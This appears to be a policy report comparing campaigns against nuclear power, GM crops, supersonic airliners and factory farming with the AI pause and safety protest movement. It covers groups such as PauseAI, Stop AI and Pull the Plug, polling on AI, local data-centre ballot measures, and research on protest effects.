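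Nuclear power's competitors also helped the opposition. In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) found that after the much worse accident at Chernobyl in 1986, fossil-fuel interests gave more to American politicians, and their donations became strongly associated with votes against nuclear power. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power, but no more likely to raise other safety issues.

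### Germany's phase-out

In 1975 farmers, winegrowers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in south-western Germany, and the utility never built it. The anti-nuclear movement helped to create the Green Party, and nobody began building a new reactor in Germany after 1982. A government that included the Greens later passed a law to phase out the existing ones.

Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of Germany's reactors in 2010, a decision worth about €73 billion in extra profits to energy companies, according to *Efficacy of AI Activism*. In March 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, and Merkel suspended the extensions three days later. Her party then lost control of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for 58 years, to a coalition led by the Greens. Within about three months of the tsunami, her government had committed to closing every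 reactor by 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, after a short delay caused by the war in Ukraine.

The accident could have this effect because Germany already had an organised anti-nuclear movement, an earlier plan for closing the plants and a party that shared the movement's aims. France also had large protests, but its government had adopted its nuclear programme in the 1970s without a public or parliamentary debate, which left opponents few chances to block it. France still gets most of its electricity from reactors.

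### What people burned instead

Germany replaced the lost nuclear power mainly with coal and imports. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha) uses hourly data from power plants to estimate that the phase-out cost society €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution.

In *The Unintended Consequences*, Winters compares German electricity output in 2017 with an estimate of what it would have been without the nuclear phase-out. Nuclear plants produced 53 terawatt-hours less. Hard coal replaced about 28 of these, net trade in electricity 10, gas 8 and lignite 6. Air pollution from power plants killed about 8,550 people, compared with an estimated 7,400 without the phase-out. The comparison assumes the same amount of renewable power in both scenarios, so it overstates the harm if the anti-nuclear movement also won support for wind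 and solar.

Estimates for other countries vary enormously:

| Comparison | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| Germany, closing half its nuclear capacity (Jarvis and colleagues, cited by AI Impacts) | 1,100 deaths a year |
| United States, making 20% of its electricity from gas instead of extra nuclear power (AI Impacts) | 2,000 deaths a year |
| United States, making the same amount from coal (AI Impacts) | 20,000 deaths a year |
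| United States after Three Mile Island, 1979–2020 (Poberejsky and Gex) | 2.3 million deaths |
| World after Chernobyl (Makarin and colleagues) | 318 million years of life |

The German estimate is the most reliable because it concerns plants that existed. The two largest estimates depend on assumptions about how many reactors countries would otherwise have built. Poberejsky and Gex imagine an American grid that is 94% nuclear, with reactors about three times as powerful as today's. Makarin and colleagues warn readers not to take their figure literally, and they could not calculate how much harm accidents at the unbuilt reactors might have caused.

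A single year of Germany's nuclear phase-out probably killed more people than radiation from Three Mile Island and Fukushima. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile. Stopping new plants may also have made the remaining ones more dangerous. Makarin and colleagues find that democracies kept old reactors running past their planned retirement dates, and that such reactors have more accidents.

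### Governments turn back to nuclear power

Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025. *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that about 62% of voters in a November 2026 referendum supported ending the phase-out policy. The parties behind the referendum argued that Taiwan's chip and AI industries needed the power. Despite the vote, a reactor still needs safety reviews and regulatory approval before it can restart.

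Spain's conservative parties, which favour nuclear power, won a general election the same weekend, though Heatmap News' *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) says energy was by no means the deciding issue. Belgium has stopped dismantling its reactors and wants to take them over from the operator, Engie, according to Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Belgiens riskante Wende in der Atompolitik*. In March 2026, Germany's far-right AfD proposed a nuclear restart, Taiwan's Central News Agency reported.

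American technology companies are also investing in reactors to power their data centres. Pendleton, Levite and Dalton caution in *New Nuclear Responsibility* that construction delays and cost overruns have repeatedly dashed hopes for new reactors in the United States. The AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations* objects that the government is fast-tracking reactors for AI in ways that raise serious safety concerns. Even if a country quickly reverses its nuclear policy, it needs years to replace the plants and skilled workers it has lost.

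### How Europe closed its market to GM crops

In February 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling purée made from GM tomatoes. They labelled it clearly and priced it below ordinary purée, and it sold well. But by 1999 British supermarkets were competing to remove GM ingredients.

In March 1996 the British government admitted that BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably spread to people, after years of assurances that beef was safe. The crisis had nothing to do with genetic engineering, but it damaged trust in the officials who vouched for GM food. Sociology Lens' *If You Plant It, They Will Come* says it cast "an important shadow" over the British protests. American GM soya arrived later that year, mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not easily avoid it. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 46% to 65% in France.

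Campaigners blocked ships, handed out leaflets at supermarkets and destroyed test fields. Extra security for one British wheat trial cost £180,000. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002.

Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and most of its large competitors had done the same by the spring of 1999. GM soya mainly saved farmers money and had almost no benefit for shoppers, so supermarkets lost little by dropping it, while a chain that kept it risked losing customers to those that had dropped it.

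Several countries had already banned GM crops that the European Union had approved, and in June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until stricter rules on labelling and tracing were in place. Together they had 30 of the 87 votes in the EU's council of ministers, where 26 were enough to block a decision. The European Commission could still have pushed approvals through, but it did not, and the EU approved no more GM crops until May 2004.

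This closed market affected companies' decisions elsewhere. In 2004 Monsanto shelved a GM wheat it had developed for North America because farmers there feared losing customers in Europe and Japan. Europe had restrained an American product without negotiating with the United States.

But the restraint was partial. The EU still imports large amounts of GM soya for animal feed, and shops do not have to label meat from animals that ate it.

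### The trade ruling and gene-edited plants

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003. Three years later its panel ruled that the moratorium had caused "undue delay" and that six countries had banned approved crops without a proper risk assessment. It did not decide whether GM food was safe.

After the ruling, supermarkets could still refuse to stock GM food and voters could still oppose it. In 2015 the EU let its members ban the cultivation of GM crops for reasons other than safety, and 19 of the 28 did so in all or part of their territory. Farmers in Europe grew about 0.1 million hectares of GM crops in 2018, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

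In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the GM law also covered plants made with newer gene-editing methods, even if their changes could have arisen naturally. In December 2025 negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament agreed to exempt many plants with limited edits that ordinary breeding could also produce. Plants edited to tolerate weedkillers would stay under the old rules. Organic farming groups had objected that the original proposal barely dealt with safety.

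### Why Americans planted what Europeans refused

In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration decided to treat most GM foods like other foods and not to require special labels. American opponents had no equivalent of the national governments that could block approvals in Europe, and American farmers adopted the crops so quickly that many soon had a reason to defend them. In a review for the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, Rowe and Watermeyer found some evidence that Americans view GM food more favourably than Europeans do.

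The United States stopped building reactors but planted GM crops, while France built reactors and rejected GM crops, so a general difference in caution between countries does not explain where opposition succeeded. Opponents did best where many people had the power to refuse approval, as in American nuclear licensing and European crop approvals.

Even in the United States, a few large buyers could end the market for a GM crop. Monsanto withdrew a GM potato in 2001 after McDonald's and other companies told their suppliers they did not want it.

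### Supersonic airliners

Congress cancelled funding for an American supersonic airliner, the Boeing 2707, in 1971. Opponents attacked its cost, its possible effects on the atmosphere and its sonic booms. The government had tested sonic booms over Oklahoma City for six months in 1964, and about a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with them.

In 1973 the United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land. Britain and France had already developed Concorde, but without overland routes it had few places to fly, and only 14 entered airline service. The ban restricted speed rather than noise, so it gave engineers little reason to design a quieter supersonic aircraft. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to repeal it and set a noise standard instead.

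### GM protests as a guide to pausing AI

Charlie Harrison, whose estimates for six protest movements appear earlier, also asked in 2023 whether the GM case suggested that protests could pause American AI development within about five years. He chose this case because GM crops were profitable and had caused no disaster. He spent 70–80 hours on the history and surveyed six expert historians, but spent only about ten hours on research into social movements. He is less confident about what the case means for AI than about the history.

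Harrison gives protest considerable credit for Europe's moratorium on GM crops. The campaign did not need huge crowds, since he found no protest in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people. It had allies in government, including Green parties, and he considered the lack of such allies the main obstacle to an AI pause. He also cites a survey of 120 experts, 67% of whom thought a sympathetic government was at least quite important to a protest movement's success.

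Some of Harrison's reasons for optimism are weaker now. In 2023 he thought biotechnology companies had probably lobbied harder than AI companies were lobbying at the time. Investors then valued Anthropic at around $5 billion, a tiny fraction of the valuation now given in its prospectus. He also recognised that GM crops mattered much less to national power than AI does, and that European governments could restrict them without a treaty.

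He doubted that pressure on companies would stop AI development, partly because the labs were not relying on short-term profits. The labs now sell to businesses on a large scale, which gives customers more influence over them. But a business that gives up AI may lose a tool its competitors keep, whereas a supermarket lost almost nothing by giving up GM soya.

Delaying tactics may also work less well against AI than they did against reactors. In a comment on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, a reader argues that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later. Opponents are therefore more likely to slow AI by delaying data centres and power plants than by delaying the software. The attempts to slow AI since 2023 provide a test of whether higher costs or lost customers restrain the labs without a treaty.

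The nuclear and GM crop cases can also be used to test whether opposition stops the wrong thing. Harrison accepts that Europe over-regulated GM crops, which scientists generally consider safe to eat. Germany closed nuclear reactors while it was still burning coal. An AI campaign could make a similar mistake if it kept useful tools out of hospitals but left a lab free to use an unreleased model to build a more capable one.

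## Protest and public opinion on AI

Opponents of nuclear power and GM crops did best where they could delay a licence or deter a large buyer. Campaigners against advanced AI have little such leverage yet. Their protests are still small, although in polls most Americans say AI is developing too fast.

### The protest groups

The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023. It is a network of local groups that calls for a temporary pause in training the most powerful general AI systems. Its most prominent branches, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, are an American one led by Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist, and a British one led by Joseph Miller, an AI safety researcher. PauseAI mostly holds small protests outside AI companies' offices and forbids members to break the law.

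According to PauseAI, that rule led Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter to found Stop AI in 2024. The group uses civil disobedience to campaign for a permanent ban on superintelligence. In February 2025, police arrested three of its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. That September, Reichstadter joined a hunger strike outside AI companies.

ControlAI runs advertising campaigns and lobbies politicians rather than holding demonstrations. It began in 2023 as an offshoot of Conjecture, an AI startup, and its head is Andrea Miotti, whose call for governments to prohibit superintelligence appears earlier. According to Transformer, ControlAI's most notable achievement is persuading British MPs and members of the House of Lords to sign a statement on AI's extinction risk.

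Pull the Plug started in Britain in late 2025. Its founders are Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. They want citizens' assemblies, which are panels of ordinary people, to make legally binding decisions about how AI should be developed.

These groups face a much richer opponent. Pull the Plug collects donations through a crowdfunding site. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by investors and AI executives, had reported raising more than $75 million by the spring of 2026, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The main funder of AI safety work is the foundation Coefficient Giving, which ControlAI has criticised at length. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.)

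### How many people turn up

Miller told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that he and one other campaigner were the only people at PauseAI's first British protest in 2023. Crowds have grown since then in London, but not in San Francisco.

| Date | Protest | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | PauseAI, London | A few dozen |
| Early 2026 | PauseAI and Pull the Plug, London | About 300 at its peak |
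| March 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred |
| September 17, 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | About two dozen |
| October 20, 2026 | Irreplaceable, 50 US cities and campuses | About two dozen in San Francisco |
| November 21, 2026 | PauseAI, London | About 1,000 |
| December 5, 2026 | Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug, London | Hundreds |

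Pull the Plug said 500 people took part in the early 2026 protest over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. PauseAI called its November march its largest so far. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) and CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* both put attendance at about 1,000.

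In 2025 researchers at Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, listed five things a movement needs: shared grievances, a trigger event, leaders with a compelling story, resources and a political system open to change. They wrote in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* that people were still more infatuated with AI than afraid of it, and that there had not yet been a trigger event.

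Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British campaign in September 2026, after news of AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. Two months later, only about 1,000 people marched. Signing up online takes little effort, so the number of sign-ups is a poor guide to how many people will join a march.

Protests against AI could succeed even if the crowds are small. The European campaign against GM crops succeeded without huge crowds, but it could threaten supermarkets with the loss of customers.

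### Extinction risk and present harms

Some campaigners mainly fear that AI will escape human control and kill everyone. Others are angry about what companies already do with it, such as copying artists' work, replacing workers or helping governments watch people. Their remedies also differ, since a pause in training new models would not pay an illustrator whose pictures a company has already used, and a copyright law would not stop anyone from building a dangerous system.

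The London march in early 2026 was an attempt to bring the two camps together. PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction, while other speakers talked about corporate power. Picture-book illustrators told Transformer that AI was "regurgitating" their work, and many marchers brought up data centres and their water use. Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI's global organisation, told the crowd that they disagreed on much but had all concluded that AI should slow down. Lurken said the two camps didn't have to compete.

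The organisers still stress different concerns. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the invitation to the December march, lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage, but does not mention extinction. It offered separate blocs for climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student marchers. Some marchers, however, carried placards reading "Stop AI before it stops us".

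A similar coalition is forming in the United States. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and national unions launched Irreplaceable in August 2026. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports that the group held a walkout in October to demand a freeze on AI development so that the public and Congress could set rules, and that an organiser from Stop the AI Race spoke at the San Francisco rally.

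Campaigns against particular harms have won more so far than campaigns to pause AI development. In 2023 Hollywood writers and actors went on strike partly over AI and won contracts that limit its use. In 2018 protests by Google's employees led the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. These protesters had more power than street protesters because their employers needed their work. But Google's withdrawal did not end Maven, because the Pentagon found other contractors, including Palantir.

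### What the polls asked

In September 2026 the AP-NORC Center asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports that 64% thought it was too fast, 8% too slow and about a quarter about right. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said it was too fast.

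Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may not want to halt it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll from the same month in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. That position is closer to what Amodei and Altman say they want than to what PauseAI wants.

Quinnipiac University asked that month: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, concludes that 73% of Americans believe there is a risk to human survival. That is probably true in a weak sense, but "could potentially" includes remote possibilities, and people can be somewhat concerned about something they think is very unlikely. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*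 (2026) also found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, and that people worried much more about humans using AI to harm others.

To check how far wording affects the results, Roser compared five surveys that drew their participants at random:

| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | March 19–23 | 1,397 | 55% expected more harm than good, 34% more good |
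| Gallup and Bentley University | May 4–11 | 3,270 | Only 9% positive |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 | More negative than positive |
| Pew | June 22–28 | 3,488 | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited |
| Ipsos | October 9–13 | 2,545 | 17% "extremely bad" for society, 2% "extremely good" |

More people were negative than positive in all five surveys, despite differences in wording. The size of the gap does depend on the wording, because many people choose a middle answer when a survey offers one, as 37% did in Pew's. When Pew first asked its question in 2021, the concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one. The ratio is now more than five to one.

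### How much voters care

Most of these questions don't require people to weigh AI against other issues. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten people said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, but about as many said the same about protecting American workers, and they didn't have to choose between the two or between AI and the price of food. A politician who knows that 64% of voters think AI is moving too fast still doesn't know how many will base their vote on the issue.

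The public seems to worry less about extinction than about other AI problems. Transformer cites a 2025 poll by the organisation Seismic in which extinction ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. The news stories of 2026 may have changed that. If they haven't, a government could satisfy most worried voters with laws on jobs and deepfakes, without restricting the frontier labs.

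Voters who care about AI may not know whom to support. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said neither party could be trusted to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans.

AI may also be becoming a partisan issue. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023 this worry was about equally common among liberals (42%) and conservatives (45%). By 2026 it had risen to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives (44%). A Republican president therefore now faces less pressure from his own supporters on this issue than a Democratic one would.

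American opinion on AI is also a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Public pressure may therefore push some governments to speed up AI development.

### Voting against data centres

On November 3, 2026, communities in ten states voted on 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings that house AI. Ohio had 21 of these measures. Trapnell (2026) reports in Newsweek's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that voters favoured restrictions in all but one of the votes. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

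*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures against data centres and rejected 13 in favour of them. The approved measures included five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoria. Nine of the 40 measures were non-binding.

The votes are still stronger evidence than a poll, because many had legal effect and some towns gave up investment and tax revenue. But the towns were not a random sample, since a measure usually reaches the ballot where people are already angry about a project. The best evidence of wider support is a Bowling Green State University poll, cited by Trapnell, in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

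Most voters' reasons were local. According to Trapnell, they worried about electricity, water, noise and land, though *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also mentions the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure. A company can answer local complaints by building its own power plant or moving to the next county, without making its models less capable. Local bans would slow frontier AI only if they spread to enough places to make compute scarce or more expensive, as local opposition did with reactors.

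Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his Republican opponent "the face of data centers". But Democrats gained seats across the country that day, so his victory is weak evidence that data centres decide elections.

### What rain reveals about protest

It is hard to tell whether a protest changes votes, because large protests tend to happen where many people already agree with the protesters. Researchers can address this by comparing protests on rainy and dry days, since rain keeps people at home whatever they believe.

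On April 15, 2009, supporters of the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, rallied across the United States. In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), the economists Andreas Madestam, Daniel Shoag and colleagues compared places where it rained that day with places that were equally likely to get rain but stayed dry. The dry places had larger rallies. They later had stronger local Tea Party groups and more Republican votes in the 2010 elections, and their representatives in Congress voted more conservatively. The study estimated that each additional protester led to between 7 and 14 more Republican votes.

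The method assumes that rain affected later votes only by keeping people away from the rally. The political scientist Jonathan Mellon has listed 194 ways weather might break that assumption in studies of this kind. Few of them seem likely to connect one wet day in April 2009 with an election 19 months later, so the result is fairly convincing.

AI protests may not have the same effect. Tea Party rallies drew hundreds of thousands of people, while a march of 1,000 people would bring only 14,000 votes, even at 14 votes per protester. Tea Party supporters also had a party to vote for, and AI campaigners can't yet tell their supporters which party to choose.

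Protest can also increase support for the protesters' opponents. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6–2.5%. Wasow then used rainfall to estimate that the violent protests after Martin Luther King's murder in April 1968 moved 1.5–7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, which probably decided that year's election for Richard Nixon.

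### Do extreme groups help moderate ones?

The more extreme wing of a movement is called its radical flank. It may make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or it may discredit the whole movement.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested how radical activists affect support for moderate groups in the same movement. In two experiments, 2,772 people read about climate or animal rights activists. Participants supported a moderate group more when another group in the movement used radical tactics, such as damaging property. Radical demands alone did not have this effect. In earlier experiments, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) found that extreme tactics reduced support for the groups that used them. A radical group may therefore help its moderate allies while making itself unpopular.

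There is some evidence of this outside the laboratory. In November 2022 members of Just Stop Oil climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and blocked traffic for days. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,400 British people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, with a larger rise among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. Support for climate policies did not change. The study had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the protests, so something else could have caused the small rise.

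In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, who worked on that study, gives Insulate Britain as another example. The group blocked roads to demand home insulation. It was unpopular and said it had failed, but more moderate groups then made progress. Rogers also warns that violence can bring down a whole movement.

AI campaigners have had to deal with violence. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in November 2025 after an alleged threat from a person linked to Stop AI, which had warned the authorities about him. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's online chat. PauseAI condemned the attack, but many social media users cheered it.

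Moderates benefit from a radical flank only if the public can tell the groups apart. That is difficult when most people have heard of neither Stop AI nor PauseAI and the names sound alike. An attack on a person is also far more extreme than a roadblock, so Wasow's results are probably a better guide to the effects of an attack than the climate studies are.

### Could a mass movement backfire?

The AI policy writer Anton Leicht thinks that campaigners should not try to build a mass movement. He believes that AI safety's two main political assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could lose both. He expects protesters with simple slogans to take over the movement and push for unworkable policies, while serious organisations suffer from being associated with people who look like cranks.

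He also worries that a coalition that must please parents, artists and the neighbours of data centres might win laws on child safety and construction but drop extinction risk from its demands. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI, shares this concern. He told Transformer that allies who understand AI poorly would overwhelm the people worried about safety, and gave the argument over data centres' water use as an example.

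Organisers reply that working quietly with officials has not achieved much that lasts. Trump cancelled one of its successes, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will pass laws on AI whether or not safety campaigners organise, and that whoever has organised will shape them. He thinks rich men in San Francisco talking about extinction will not bring hundreds of people to a protest. John Sherman, who runs a group that warns the public about extinction risk, accepts that the movement will have to take "side roads" through other issues to get to that subject.

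The data-centre votes support part of each argument. McCoy is right that people who feel an immediate harm are easier to mobilise, since local campaigns have won binding limits and protests about extinction have not. But those limits support Leicht's argument, because they do not restrict how capable a model may be or whether a lab may use it to build the next one.

A coalition could best answer his objection by agreeing on a demand that would directly affect frontier development. Everyone who marched in London could support "slow down", but it isn't specific enough for a legislator to turn into law. Rogers says climate groups could use very different tactics because they all wanted to limit warming, and she isn't sure AI campaigners can find a goal they share as widely.

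Time is the other difficulty. Miller finds hope in the British campaign against slavery, which overcame an industry deeply embedded in the economy. But that campaign took 20 years to end the slave trade and about 30 more to end slavery, and many PauseAI supporters think the decisive years for AI will be over by 2030.

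## Animal advocacy against the meat industry, compared with the AI safety movement

The British campaign against slavery took about fifty years. The modern animal movement is already that old, counting from the philosopher Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975), and it has not come close to ending the meat industry. But advocates have helped to close fur farms in much of Europe and to get almost half of America's laying hens out of cages. Their most productive method has been the corporate campaign, in which they pressure a named company to adopt a specific policy. Some AI safety campaigners want to copy this method.

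### Promises to stop buying caged eggs

Egg producers used to keep nearly all their hens in battery cages, which are too small for a bird to spread her wings. Lewis Bollard, who runs the farm animal programme at the foundation Coefficient Giving, counts more than 300 American food companies that promised between 2015 and 2017 to stop using eggs from caged hens, mostly by 2025. Fewer than 50 full-time advocates won these pledges. (Coefficient Giving has funded many such campaigns, so Bollard is not a neutral observer.)

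The campaigns then spread to other countries. Bollard and Buckland (2025), in *Crunch time for cage-free*, report that more than 2,700 companies worldwide have made pledges and more than 1,400 have carried them out. The share of hens living outside cages has risen steeply:

| | About 2015 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 13% | 45% |
| Europe | 44% | 62% |
| Britain | 50% | 82% |

The American cage-free share has since reached about 48%. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) counted 148.8 million cage-free hens in June 2026, out of roughly 312 million hens that lay eggs for people to eat (USDA, *Chickens and Eggs*, 2026).

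Campaigners often quote a more flattering figure of 92%. Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled* explains that 1,147 companies tracked by a coalition of campaign groups have kept this share of their pledges due by 2024. The figure leaves out pledges due in 2025, the deadline most of the American companies chose, and counts a small restaurant chain the same as a large supermarket chain.

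A cage-free pledge costs a company very little until it falls due, and many companies missed the 2025 deadline. Walmart and Kroger backed away from their promises before it arrived. Land O'Lakes and HP Hood removed their policies (Sustainable Food Business, *US food manufacturers abandoning cage free commitments*). Every major Canadian grocer made the pledge in 2016, but none had fulfilled it by October 2025 (Bohrson, 2025, *Mercy For Animals releases report showing Canadian retailers failing*).

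Companies blamed bird flu, high prices and weak demand. Bollard and Buckland reply that a dozen cage-free eggs cost only 19 cents more to produce. A Target store in Chicago charged $2.99 for caged eggs and $1.70 more for cage-free ones. In Michigan, which bans the sale of caged eggs, Target sold cage-free eggs for $2.99. Supermarkets probably earn a bigger margin on cage-free eggs when they also sell cheaper caged ones, which gives them a reason to keep both.

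It is hard to say how much of the change the campaigns caused. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* cautions that laws may explain some of the pledges, since ten American states have banned battery cages or restricted the sale of caged eggs. Bollard and Buckland accept that laws may account for most of the progress at the slowest companies. But laws cannot explain all of the change, because Costco and Trader Joe's have mostly stopped selling caged eggs even in states that allow them.

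Advocates also disagree about how much the hens gain. In *The Failure of Cage-Free Housing Systems to Reduce Overall Hen Suffering* (2026), PETA finds only minimal improvements and argues that the label gives shoppers a false picture of happy hens. Sentient's *Almost Half of All Eggs in the U.S. Are Now “Cage-Free”* cites a study estimating that leaving the cage spares each hen about 7,000 hours of pain. Cage-free housing does improve hens' lives, but cruelty remains, since farms can still crowd thousands of birds into one room and trim their beaks.

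### Laws on cages and fur

The European Union banned battery cages from 2012 but still allows "enriched" cages, which are slightly larger and have a perch and a nest. After about 1.4 million people signed a petition, the European Commission promised in 2021 to propose a ban on cages for hens, pigs, calves, rabbits and several other animals. According to EUbusiness, the proposal was due by the end of 2023.

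The European Commission missed its deadline for proposing a cage ban. The European's *How the EU abandoned its cage ban promise* describes reports that industry lobbyists used "privileged channels" to senior officials, and says the Commission had to answer for its inaction before the EU's Court of Justice in March 2026. In July the Commission said it intended to propose new rules for laying hens and meat chickens by the end of 2026. A draft of the plan scheduled a proposal on pigs for the second quarter of 2027, according to Animal Equality (2026). National governments and the European Parliament would still have to agree, and farmers would then need time to comply.

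In 2018 California voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale of eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very tight confinement, even on farms in other states. Humane World Action Fund (2026) puts the votes in favour at more than 7.5 million. Pork producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms across the country, but the Supreme Court ruled against them 5–4 in May 2023.

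The producers then turned to Congress. In April 2026 the House of Representatives voted 224–200 for a farm bill that included the "Save Our Bacon Act". The act would stop states from applying stricter standards than other states to the products they allow on sale, according to The New Lede's *Controversial Farm Bill measure targeting state animal laws heads to Senate showdown* (2026). The radio station KFGO reported that the pork producers' council celebrated the bill for containing every policy it had asked for. In September the Senate's agriculture committee voted 12–11 for its own version without the provision, but Amundson and Block (2026) warn that the provision could return when the two chambers negotiate a final bill. A single vote in Congress could therefore undo much of what advocates won from voters and defended in court.

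Fur farming is one of the few businesses that advocates have driven out of whole countries. Britain passed a ban in 2000, and about twenty other European countries have done the same. Poland, the EU's largest producer, adopted a law in December 2025 that closes its fur farms by the end of 2033. World production fell by more than four-fifths in the decade after 2014, partly because fashion had changed and because Denmark killed all its farmed mink in 2020 after the animals caught COVID-19. Advocates also had an easier task because fur is a luxury that few people buy and few workers depend on.

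### An industry that keeps growing

People now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, roughly ten times as many as in 1961, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The human population less than tripled in that time. Most of the increase in slaughter came from chickens, as people in many countries grew richer and ate more meat. The animal movement has not reversed this trend, though nobody knows what the total would be without it.

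Farming interests have also targeted the movement's use of undercover footage, one of its most effective tools. From 2012, Iowa, Utah, Idaho and other states passed laws to deter activists from filming on farms. Federal courts struck down Utah's law and much of Idaho's for violating freedom of speech, but in 2024 an appeals court upheld two of Iowa's newer laws.

Some meat producers have tried to keep cultivated meat off the market. Companies grow it from animal cells, and it could in principle replace slaughter. Italy banned it in 2023 after a campaign by the farmers' association Coldiretti, and by the end of 2025 seven American states had passed bans or temporary bans. Cattle ranchers backed Florida's ban, though the Meat Institute, whose members include large meat companies, opposed it. Ranchers have little prospect of selling cultivated meat themselves, whereas DuPont could sell substitutes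 for CFCs.

### How a corporate campaign works

Campaigners start with a demand that costs companies little, is easy to check and is already standard at some competitor. A demand to buy only eggs certified as cage-free by 2025 leaves much less room for argument than a demand to treat animals well, which a company can agree to without changing anything.

Animal advocates usually approach companies in private first. If companies refuse to change, advocates choose one and target it with petitions, protests, advertisements and appeals to its customers. Some groups offer companies advice, while others threaten their reputation. When the targeted company agrees, campaigners praise it in public and move on to a rival, which can no longer say that the change is impossible. They also have to keep monitoring companies, which may let their promises lapse.

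In late 2024, Ahold Delhaize, which owns Food Lion, Stop & Shop and other American supermarkets, postponed its cage-free egg deadline from 2025 to 2032. According to Vox's *The real reason all of your eggs still aren't cage-free* (2026), activists spent the next year protesting at its headquarters near Amsterdam and running Super Bowl advertisements in New England, where many of its stores are. In March 2026 the company agreed to set targets every two years, report its progress annually and put up signs pointing shoppers to cage-free eggs.

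The agreement kept the 2032 deadline, so a year of work by many of the largest American animal groups won a firmer version of a promise the company had already broken. It may matter more for its effect on other companies, which *Some good news Ahold Delhaize to go cage free* describes as waiting to see whether the campaign would succeed before deciding what to do.

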